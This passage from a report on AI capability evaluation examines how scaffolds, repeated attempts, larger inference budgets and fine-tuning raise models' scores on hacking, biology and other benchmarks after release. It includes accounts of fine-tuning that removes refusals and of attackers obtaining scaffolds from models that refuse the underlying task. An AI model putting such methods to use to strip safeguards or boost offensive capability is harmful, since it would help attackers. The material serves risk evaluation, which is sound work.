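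Other studies of coding also found small differences. Liu and Han tested seven models and, unlike most researchers, repeated runs with the same setup. On the 45 hard tasks, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. Switching models changed 26%. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that success rates differed by at most 8 points between three scaffolds, although the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of about 40. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that none of three scaffolds improved on a minimal one for any of four models. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of one scaffold with a fixed model and found that later releases used nearly twice as many tokens without a corresponding gain in quality. Upgrading an already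 good coding scaffold therefore seems unlikely to make an old model much more capable.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found much larger effects in *Just a Wrapper?*, which analyses results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The paper that introduced the leaderboard, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, reports 21,730 agent runs on tasks from coding to customer service. The leaderboard typically tests a model on each benchmark with a general scaffold and with one made for that benchmark. In the strongest cases, the specialised scaffold matched the general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. After controlling for cost and benchmark, Gundlach and colleagues found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model.

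The effects of scaffolds also varied. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, a scaffold that makes the model debug its own code consistently improved accuracy and reduced cost. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, file reading and several steps of reasoning, a specialised scaffold helped some models and harmed others.

Gundlach and colleagues stress that all these results are relative to one general scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python. They also warn that specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks. By contrast, *General Agent Evaluation* compared five general-purpose agents on six benchmarks and found that the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of agent, although changing the agent moved a single model's results by up to 12 points. In an earlier version of the paper, with three models, the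 choice of model accounted for 85 times as much of the variation in results as the choice of agent.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the share of variation depends on what the researchers compare. Five general-purpose agents probably differ less from one another than a specialised scaffold does from a general one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the scaffold often matters more than the model. But they limit this claim to long tasks and models of comparable strength, where the choice of model already matters less. The share of variation also doesn't show how much a particular model could gain after release.

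Starace (2026) addresses that question more directly in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. He registered his hypotheses before collecting data, then ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts at each. The first scaffold was a standard ReAct loop. The second divided the work between a planner, an actor that used the tools and a rater that checked the answer. In the third, the model wrote one plan, then carried it out. The table gives accuracy on the 86 harder questions.

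| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 43% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 62% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 70% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

A fault in Anthropic's interface ended some Claude runs in the two planning scaffolds, and the table counts those runs as failures. If they are excluded, Opus 4.7 reaches 84% in the scaffold with a rater, and its gain over ReAct doubles from 14 points to 28. Starace emphasises the larger figure. The true gain is probably between the two, because the lost runs may have involved harder questions than average.

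Better planning may not explain the gain, because the scaffolds also had different tools. The ReAct agent had to operate a web browser, while the others had a search tool and a text editor. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and Opus 4.7's scores with them were within about a point of each other when the faulty runs were excluded. Much of its gain over ReAct may therefore have come from easier retrieval. For other models, the design of the loop clearly mattered. Gemini scored 11 points higher when it planned once and then executed, while Haiku scored 20 points lower.

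Starace also turned off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, so the planning scaffolds may have replaced reasoning the models would normally do themselves. An evaluator who leaves reasoning on might see smaller gains from the scaffolds.

### Why the gains differ so much

The quality of the first scaffold probably explains most of the disagreement. The old hacking agent had such tight limits that a competent replacement had much to fix, while METR's basic scaffold already worked well. Liu and Han cite an even clearer case: the same scaffold scored 19.1% on a coding benchmark with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one. An evaluator who accepted the first figure would have mistaken a software problem for a limit of the model. Starace recommends trying at least one alternative scaffold, which takes little work and can catch such mistakes.

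How much a scaffold helps also depends on the task. Rodionov's instruction to stop and report raised scores on unfamiliar games but made little consistent difference to command-line work. Developers train their models heavily on coding, so the models may already have learned much of what a scaffold could add. The small gains in coding may be a reasonable guide to how much scaffolds help with some hacking tasks, but a poor guide for tasks such as planning biological experiments. METR's 2024 worry about tasks far from a model's training applies to the latter.

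On the easier GAIA questions, the choice of scaffold mattered less for stronger models, as Starace predicted and many people expect. With the faulty runs excluded, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. Opus had little room to improve on the easy questions but plenty on the hard ones. Dangerous tasks that a model mostly fails also leave room for improvement, although a scaffold may not be able to achieve it.

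### Scaffolds that stronger models write

An old model may also benefit from tools that later models write. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this by asking various models to build a scaffold for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, without changing its parameters. The tasks came from four benchmarks that test reasoning about what people believe, want and intend, such as predicting where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were away. Each builder received 195 questions with answers, wrote a scaffold, studied its mistakes and revised it. The researchers then tested each finished scaffold on the full set of 3,900 questions.

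Without a scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.49 across the four benchmarks. With one, it averaged 0.76 over 57 runs, and every run beat the original score. With the best scaffold, which GPT-5.5 wrote, it reached 0.91. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 without a scaffold, so a good scaffold raised the score more than switching to the larger model did.

Builders generally did better when they were stronger or reasoned for longer. Scaffolds by Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.71 at its lowest reasoning setting and 0.86 at its highest. But GPT-5.4-mini also raised its own score to an average of 0.68 by building a scaffold for itself, so evaluators could have found part of the gain without a stronger model. A scaffold that people had designed for such questions scored highest, at 0.94. The stronger models therefore made a good scaffold easy to produce, but did not exceed what human designers could achieve.

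It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-5.4-mini, because the builders often wrote ordinary code that answered questions without calling the model. On the benchmark with the most regular questions, code and fixed rules answered about 94% of them on average. In one run by Opus 4.7, they answered nearly all the questions and scored 0.88. That score shows that Opus 4.7 could turn the benchmark into a program. It is not evidence of a hidden ability in GPT-5.4-mini, because anyone with the program could run it without that model.

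The builders also had solved examples to learn from. Someone building a scaffold for a dangerous task may have no such examples, or no safe and quick way to check whether an attempt worked. Gains were also smaller for a stronger model. Gemini 3.5 Flash started at 0.76 and gained 0.11 on average, and the scaffolds sometimes lowered its scores on benchmarks where it already did well.

Other experiments tested whether a scaffold developed with one model helps another. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports that a scaffold optimised by and for Claude Opus 4.6 raised the score of the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 from 30.0% to 35.6% on GAIA2, a set of tasks for AI agents. This is a modest but direct example of a later model's work improving a model that was already released. In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026), a scaffold developed with a Qwen model raised that model's success rate from 29.2%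 to 78.0%. It also raised the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, from 84.4% to 93.6%, so a scaffold can help a stronger model than the one it was developed with.

*Reinforcement Building* (2026) tested whether scaffolds transfer between models on defensive software security, which is closer to the abilities that worry developers. A scaffold made for Muse-Glimmer-30B raised Gemma-4-31B's score by 24.5 points because it contained general repair procedures that Gemma lacked, but it lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by 12.2 points. A scaffold made for Gemma raised its score by 32.2 points and took only a few hundred practice attempts to build. Someone with a particular open-weight model could therefore have a scaffold built for it instead of relying on one made for another model.

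An attacker with full access to a stronger model would usually have little reason to improve an older one. But if the stronger model refuses the dangerous task, it may still write a general-purpose scaffold, which looks like ordinary software, and the attacker could use that to improve the older model. Scaffolds can also leak. Gundlach and colleagues note that the code for Claude Code's scaffold leaked by accident in March, and they warn that a leaked scaffold that works with many models could improve all of them at once. Before release, evaluators can ask the strongest available model to build a scaffold for the model they are testing, but they cannot test it with scaffolds built by future models.

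## More attempts and longer runs

Even without a better prompt or scaffold, a user can get more from a model by paying for more tokens. In parallel scaling, the user starts the same task afresh many times and keeps an attempt that worked. In serial scaling, the user lets a single attempt run for longer, so that the model has time to explore, notice mistakes and try something else. The model can then build on what it found earlier in the run, which separate attempts don't allow, but an early mistake can also spoil everything after it.

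### The chance of success in k attempts

Suppose a model has a fixed chance p of solving a task each time it tries, and that one attempt has no influence on the next. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success, known as pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 2% chance of success per attempt, ten attempts will produce at least one success 18% of the time, and a hundred attempts 87% of the time. An evaluator who tries the task ten times will probably see only failures, while a user who tries it a hundred times will probably succeed. Ten failures in a row are weak evidence of inability, because a model with a 26% chance per attempt would still produce them about one time in twenty.

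Evaluators don't know p and have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. The obvious method is to divide successes by attempts and put the result into the formula, but on average this gives too low a figure, because overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating it lowers the result. The standard remedy uses the number of attempts, N, and the number of successes, C:

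pass@k = 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k).

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no success. With one success in ten attempts, half of all sets of five include the success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. The obvious method gives 41%. The better formula works only for k up to N, and if every attempt failed, it gives zero for every such k. It can't be used to estimate how a model that failed ten times would do in a thousand attempts.

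In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each of a range of mathematics and programming problems. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. For Gemma-2B, a small Google model, coverage of a set of competitive programming problems rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, above the 43% that the best system at the time solved in a single attempt.

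For most models and tasks, coverage c followed a curve of the form

log c ≈ a·k^b,

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. As k grows, log c shrinks towards zero and coverage approaches 100%. This relationship is a power law, and it is surprising at first, because a single problem does not behave this way. For one problem with a fixed p, the chance of failing every attempt falls exponentially, which is much faster. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces the difference to the mix of problems. Some have very small values of p, and these keep adding new successes long after the model has solved the easy ones.

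In a made-up benchmark, a third of the problems have a p of 10%, a third 1% and a third 0.1%. Ten attempts per problem give a coverage of 25%, a hundred give 58% and a thousand give 88%. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 30 percentage points, although the extra successes come from different problems each time.

The power law is therefore a poor guide to any one dangerous task, which may have a p of 1% or a p too small to matter. It also has exceptions. It poorly fitted one Llama model's results on formal proofs, and all eight models in the Pythia family failed every competitive programming problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Repetition didn't help the Pythia models because they had practically no chance of success. Brown and colleagues suspect that their training data contained too little code.

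### Telling a success from a failure

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, even if nobody could tell which one. To benefit from high coverage, a user needs a verifier, a reliable way to tell whether an attempt has succeeded. Some tasks come with one, such as formal proofs, which a proof checker accepts or rejects, and hacking exercises, where finding the flag shows that the attempt succeeded.

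Without a reliable way to check answers, most of the gain from extra attempts disappears. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct attempt a set of mathematics problems repeatedly. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts per problem, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When an answer had to be chosen without the answer key, the best selection method improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Choosing the most common answer fails whenever the correct answer is rare, and a second model used to score the answers could not reliably recognise the rare correct ones either.

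Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that a verifier that makes mistakes limits the accuracy a user can reach through repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of being correct and passing the check, and a probability f of being wrong and passing anyway. If a user keeps trying until an answer passes, the probability that it is correct is p / (p + f), and more attempts don't change that. If p is 2% and f is 1%, the accepted answer is correct two times in three. On a harder task where p is 0.1% and f is still 1%, it is correct only one time in eleven.

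Stroebl and colleagues tested this on two sets of short programming problems whose tests cover only part of what the code should do. Weaker models produced more false positives, meaning wrong programs that passed the tests, so no number of attempts let them match the single-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong model. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten. This casts some doubt on the 56% from SWE-bench Lite, since the software tests used to count successes may have accepted some faulty repairs. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same code, but the overall result was similar without those problems.

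Repeated attempts are well suited to hacking because an attacker usually knows an attack has worked when it gives them access. Testing a plan for a biological weapon requires laboratory work, which takes materials, skill and time. A hundred different plans from a model are therefore of limited use to someone who cannot tell which would work.

The formula for pass@k also assumes that a failed attempt leaves the task unchanged. This is true of a hacking exercise that restarts in the same state every time, but a real login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords, and a failed intrusion can leave traces that lead the defenders to close the hole. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each failure has a 10% chance of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. The attacker's chance of getting in is then about 17%, even with unlimited attempts.

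Attackers can avoid some of this by practising elsewhere. If they have their own copy of the target's software, they can fail thousands of times in private and then use a working attack once. They can also spread their attempts over many targets. They have much less chance to practise stealing a particular company's data without its security staff noticing. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that evaluators add environments with active defenders, because capture-the-flag exercises and passive targets don't include them.

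### Longer runs on hacking tasks

For a long time, limiting the steps or tokens a model could use had little effect on evaluation results. Models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from errors, so raising the limit mostly made evaluations more expensive. In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular published evidence that this had changed.

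AISI and Irregular each ran a selection of their own private hacking tasks on models released through November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, with a scaffold that condensed the transcript as it grew, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, so price alone would not have stopped a determined user from getting the same results. Testing is expensive for evaluators mainly because they need many tasks and several runs of each.

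The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 points per doubling. If the capability threshold were 20%, an evaluator who stopped at 2 million tokens would wrongly conclude that the model was well below it.

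Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at small budgets, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for someone who wants the most successes for their money. It is less suitable for testing an inability claim, because a hard task that the model solves only at a larger budget still counts against the claim.

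AISI acknowledges that its samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate success rates precisely. It also could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, although with the same type of scaffold, newer models gained more than older ones.

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker must complete a long chain of steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and the other is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The operator needed no particular skill to do this.

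The 59% is probably a relative increase, which would take Claude Opus 4.6 from an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens to between 15 and 16. The best single run reached 22 steps. Over the whole period, newer models mattered more than larger budgets, since GPT-4o had averaged only 1.7 steps with the same 10 million tokens. On the industrial range, the best models averaged fewer than 1.5 of the 7 steps.

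In later tests, AISI found that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview got past these limits, completing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. These gains came from different models, not from giving Opus 4.6 a larger budget.

Larger budgets help more with some security tasks than with others. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used finished runs to calculate what each model would have scored under lower spending limits. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, success rose with spending, though the gains varied widely between models. On BOTS v1, which tests defensive investigation, more spending and tool use brought no meaningful improvement, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than some other models.

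### Larger budgets outside hacking

The broadest test so far is AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026), which covered 12 models and seven benchmarks, though not every model on every benchmark. The main experiment used three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5 on five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (real programming problems), FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and HealthBench (medical advice). For hacking, the researchers reused earlier AISI results from 71 capture-the-flag tasks and The Last Ones.

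Every model in the main experiment used the same simple ReAct scaffold, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. It could submit an answer, think further and submit another, up to 999 times. In half of the runs it received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. Each model made five runs per task under each condition. To save tokens, a second model ended a run once three consecutive answers were essentially the same.

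The researchers then compared scores at each benchmark's usual budget with scores at their much larger one. The table shows the gain, averaged across the six models. Where published tests use a range of budgets, the top of that range counts as the usual budget. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
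|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The TerminalBench score rose only 1.3 points because its usual token budget was already close to the larger one. It rose almost as fast per tenfold increase in tokens as the FrontierMath score. The HealthBench score barely changed, even with over 600 times as many tokens. The SWE-Bench Pro score had little left to gain beyond 16 million tokens, but an evaluator who used a much smaller budget could still have measured a much lower score.

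The two gains of about 12 points are much less certain than they look. McFadyen and colleagues don't define the ± figures. If the figures show how much the six models' gains varied, some models gained little and others perhaps 20 points. If they show uncertainty about the average, the true average could be anywhere from about 1 point to more than 20. Either way, 12 points is a poor prediction of a particular model's gain. The FrontierMath result also comes from only 12 problems, so each is worth more than 8 points.

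The scoring also assumed a perfect verifier, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even when the model had not identified which one. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget raised the score by 15.5 points when the model was told whether its answers were correct and by 8.3 when it was not. A user who has no answer key and needs one final answer might gain even less.

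The same problem affects the comparison between one long run and many short ones. McFadyen and colleagues divided the largest token budget among ten separate runs and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. This raised the average score by 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 28 on HealthBench, but by only 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks. On the two with the largest gains, a real user would have no automatic way to pick out the successful run. On the mathematics and software tasks, where a program can check the result, each run needed many tokens to make progress, so splitting the budget helped only near the top of the range of budgets.

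### How the researchers detect a plateau

A curve that is still rising when the evaluator stops shows only a minimum for what the model can do. To decide whether a curve had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues compared the score y at the largest budget with the score at half that budget:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2).

Here g is the current rate of improvement, in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treated the curve as having reached a plateau if g was below 1. For example, a model that scores 60.0% with 5 million tokens and 60.2% with 10 million has a g of 0.7, so its curve counts as having reached a plateau. If it scores 60.6% with 10 million instead, g is 2.0 and the curve counts as still rising.

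By this rule, all ten models tested on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, and all six tested on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual budget. Results on the other benchmarks varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both stopped improving on The Last Ones, but Sonnet got stuck early and Mythos had completed most of the steps.

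The rule is sensitive to chance when there are few runs. With 12 FrontierMath problems and five runs of each, one success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points and pushes g above 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, with 500 runs, two such successes are needed. A single lucky run could therefore change the FrontierMath verdict from "level" to "still rising".

The test itself can also cause a plateau. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, the rule against repeated answers ended at least 92% of the runs without feedback. Most of these runs ended before using the full budget, so a flat curve shows that the models stopped producing new answers in this scaffold. A scaffold that pushed them towards different approaches might have got further with the same number of tokens. For this reason, McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a conservative lower bound.

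### Why newer models gain more from large budgets

McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement between model generations into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of its runs. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it uses to solve them. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, greater reliability on all except HealthBench, and greater efficiency on four.

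Reliability probably matters so much because small errors compound over long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time but can't recover from mistakes, it finishes fewer than 1% of its runs. At 99% per step, it finishes 37%. An older model that has gone wrong may use the rest of its tokens on a dead end, while a newer one is more likely to be on a useful path when it gets extra tokens, or to detect that it isn't.

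Longer tasks also need more tokens. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need. The tokens required rose roughly in proportion to human time, although individual tasks varied a lot. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which lowers the scores of newer models that could have solved them but not of older models that would have failed anyway.

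AISI measured how a larger token budget affects the time horizon for hacking tasks, defined here as the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The larger budget also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

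Extra parallel attempts, by contrast, tended to help newer models less. On FrontierMath, the three most recent models scored lower when the researchers split the largest budget into ten runs than when they used it all on one. An evaluator who uses an older model to estimate the effect of a larger budget could therefore underestimate the gain from longer runs and overestimate the gain from extra attempts, and any margin based on that estimate could be wrong.

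### The dispute over diminishing returns

Larger inference budgets also matter to regulators, because several laws single out powerful models by the computation used to train them, counted in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). The philosopher Toby Ord first argued that inference could undermine such rules in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025). A later version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that might use 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. Someone with only a few important tasks could use 100,000 times more, because they would not need that much inference for everything the model does. Ord mentions that this could increase the danger when the task is finding the information needed to get chemical or biological weapons.

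Ord accepts that current methods often reach plateaus that no amount of computation can overcome, but he expects developers to keep moving those plateaus. He points out that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

In slides for a 2026 guest lecture in Stanford's reinforcement learning course CS224R, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown calls safety evaluations "broken" because they typically spend less than $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million on inference. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, he proposes that developers report performance as a curve showing how it changes with the amount of computation used, and update their risk frameworks to cover realistic heavy use.

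Ruiloba Portilla (2026) replied to Ord in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an August 2026 essay from a fellowship run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He found that scores levelled off at some number of tokens for models from every period he examined, and that models with more training scored higher with the same amount of inference. He concludes that a model's training limits how much inference can add, so training compute thresholds remain useful. MIRI's Technical Governance Team has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, but the essay does not necessarily represent MIRI's position.

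The two agree more than this suggests. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that saving one factor of ten in training takes about 1.4 factors of ten more inference. At that rate, Ord's example would take about 16,000 times more inference, close to Ord's 10,000. The data behind the estimate imply a slightly lower rate. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models with about 10²⁴ FLOP of training needed 1.6 million tokens, and models with ten times the training needed 111,300. That is a factor of 14, or about 1.2 factors of ten, so Ord's example would take about 3,000 times more inference. The two disagree about whether extra inference can replace that much training or stops helping at a plateau.

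Ruiloba Portilla's data are poorly suited to settling this. He mostly compared different models that used different numbers of tokens, so a flat line in his graphs does not show that any one model had stopped improving. All four benchmarks in his main analysis consist of questions and answers, and the token counts appear to be totals for a whole benchmark. For the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, 1.6 million tokens is at most about 8,000 per question, while AISI's hacking runs had thousands of times as many. He also found that scores generally peaked at higher token counts over time, which fits AISI's finding that newer models can use larger budgets.

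Part of the dispute comes from the phrase "diminishing returns", which can mean either that each gain takes more tokens than the last or that further tokens add nothing (a plateau). AISI's hacking results show the first, with each further gain taking twice as many tokens as the one before. Ruiloba Portilla is right that both occur, and AISI also found plateaus on HealthBench and, for most models, on Humanity's Last Exam when they got no feedback. But on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, the kind closest to a real danger, performance was still rising at the largest token budget.

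Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that he also left out repeated sampling, where a very large budget could matter most. At $10 a run, $10 million would pay for a million attempts. If a model had a one-in-a-million chance of finding a particular software flaw on each attempt, and the attacker could check each attempt in private, the chance of at least one success would be about 63%. An evaluator with $100 could make only ten attempts, and would almost certainly be unable to tell that model from one with no chance of finding the flaw.

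## Fine-tuning by downstream users

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, unlike prompts, scaffolds and larger inference budgets, so anyone who gets a copy of the altered model can use it without repeating the training. The gains vary greatly. Researchers spent less than $80 to restore an ability they had deliberately kept out of a model, while fine-tuning by OpenAI's own specialists hardly improved one of its models at hacking.

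### How fine-tuning changes a model

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects examples of a task, each with a good answer. For each example, the model assigns a probability to every token of the answer, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make those tokens more likely. After enough examples, the model tends to produce similar answers to new questions. The method works only if a person or another model has already produced good answers.

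Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers instead. The model attempts a task many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. This suits tasks that a program can check, such as hacking exercises. But the model has to succeed occasionally, or there is nothing to reinforce. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt will succeed about 20 times in a thousand attempts, while one with a one-in-a-million chance will probably never succeed in that many.

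Adjusting every parameter of a large model takes a lot of computer memory. A popular shortcut called LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them. Suppose part of the model multiplies its input by a square table of numbers, W, with d rows and d columns. LoRA replaces W with

W + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is much smaller than d. If d is 4,096 and r is 16, W contains about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together contain about 131,000, or less than 1% as many. People can therefore fine-tune models on much cheaper hardware, although such a small addition may hold less new information than full training could.

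### Refusals, skills and missing knowledge

Fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing requests, improve its performance on a task, or add facts missing from its earlier training. Removing refusals has no bearing on a claim that the model is unable to do something.

Training can change a model's attitudes with little effect on its abilities. *Bioalignment* (2026) describes a harmless experiment in which fine-tuning shifted two small models' attitudes toward biological systems. Their scores on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within 2.5% of the originals. For one model, 544 training examples were enough to shift its attitude measurably.

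Removing refusals can look like a large gain in ability if an evaluator compares only the scores. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI fine-tuned it, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%, but much of that rise came from knowledge the model already had.

Practice can improve a skill, such as finding the mistake in a procedure, but it can't supply a fact that appears nowhere in the model's training data. The trainer needs data that contains the fact. Some developers therefore remove hazardous material before they train a model, hoping that users will find it hard to put back.

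### Open weights and fine-tuning services

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its parameters. The customer supplies examples or a scoring rule, and the company trains a private copy on its own machines. The company can screen the training data, test the altered model and shut it down. Screening can fail, and in 2024 Halawi and colleagues got harmful training past it. The customer is still limited to the methods the company offers, a restriction METR ran into when it tried to improve GPT-4.

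With open weights, a user can choose any training method, work in private and share the modified model. The user can also read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, which may contain information that never appears in its answers. In its documentation for gpt-oss, OpenAI accepts that tests of an open-weight model should therefore cover the ways a malicious user could realistically modify it.

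### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes a technically skilled attacker who has good reinforcement learning software, can collect specialist data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers played this attacker using OpenAI's own training software, which few real attackers could match.

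OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to test whether it could reach the High capability level in the company's risk framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI did not fine-tune gpt-oss for AI self-improvement, because the model was far below High in that area and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

To remove refusals, the researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests. For biology, they also trained it to search the web while reasoning and to answer specialist questions. They gave it extra practice at finding errors in laboratory protocols, its weakest area. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag exercises and gave the model a command line and a browser that blocked pages with solutions.

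Wallace and colleagues mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. In biology, they also tested the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table compares the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3 and with PhD biologists.

| Biology test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
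| Long questions about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 63% for a high-scoring expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | One point above |
| Errors in published protocols | 42% for the median expert | Below | Below |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for a high-scoring expert | Below | Below |

In separate tests with SecureBio, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and using the browser, so the specialist training, which was the most likely to teach new skills, seems to have added less. Taking the model's most common answer over repeated attempts did not help.

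The gains in hacking were smaller still. Fine-tuning raised the score on professional-level exercises slightly, but the increase could be due to chance, and the model remained 3 percentage points behind o3. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. The researchers also tried supervised training on successful solutions from a stronger OpenAI model, and a scaffold in which gpt-oss proposed several actions and chose the best, but neither added more than 4 points.

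The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its scores. Even after training with the browser, the model did not try to use it in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly, misreading tool output or abandoning a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent, so there was little left for a few hundred more exercises to fix.

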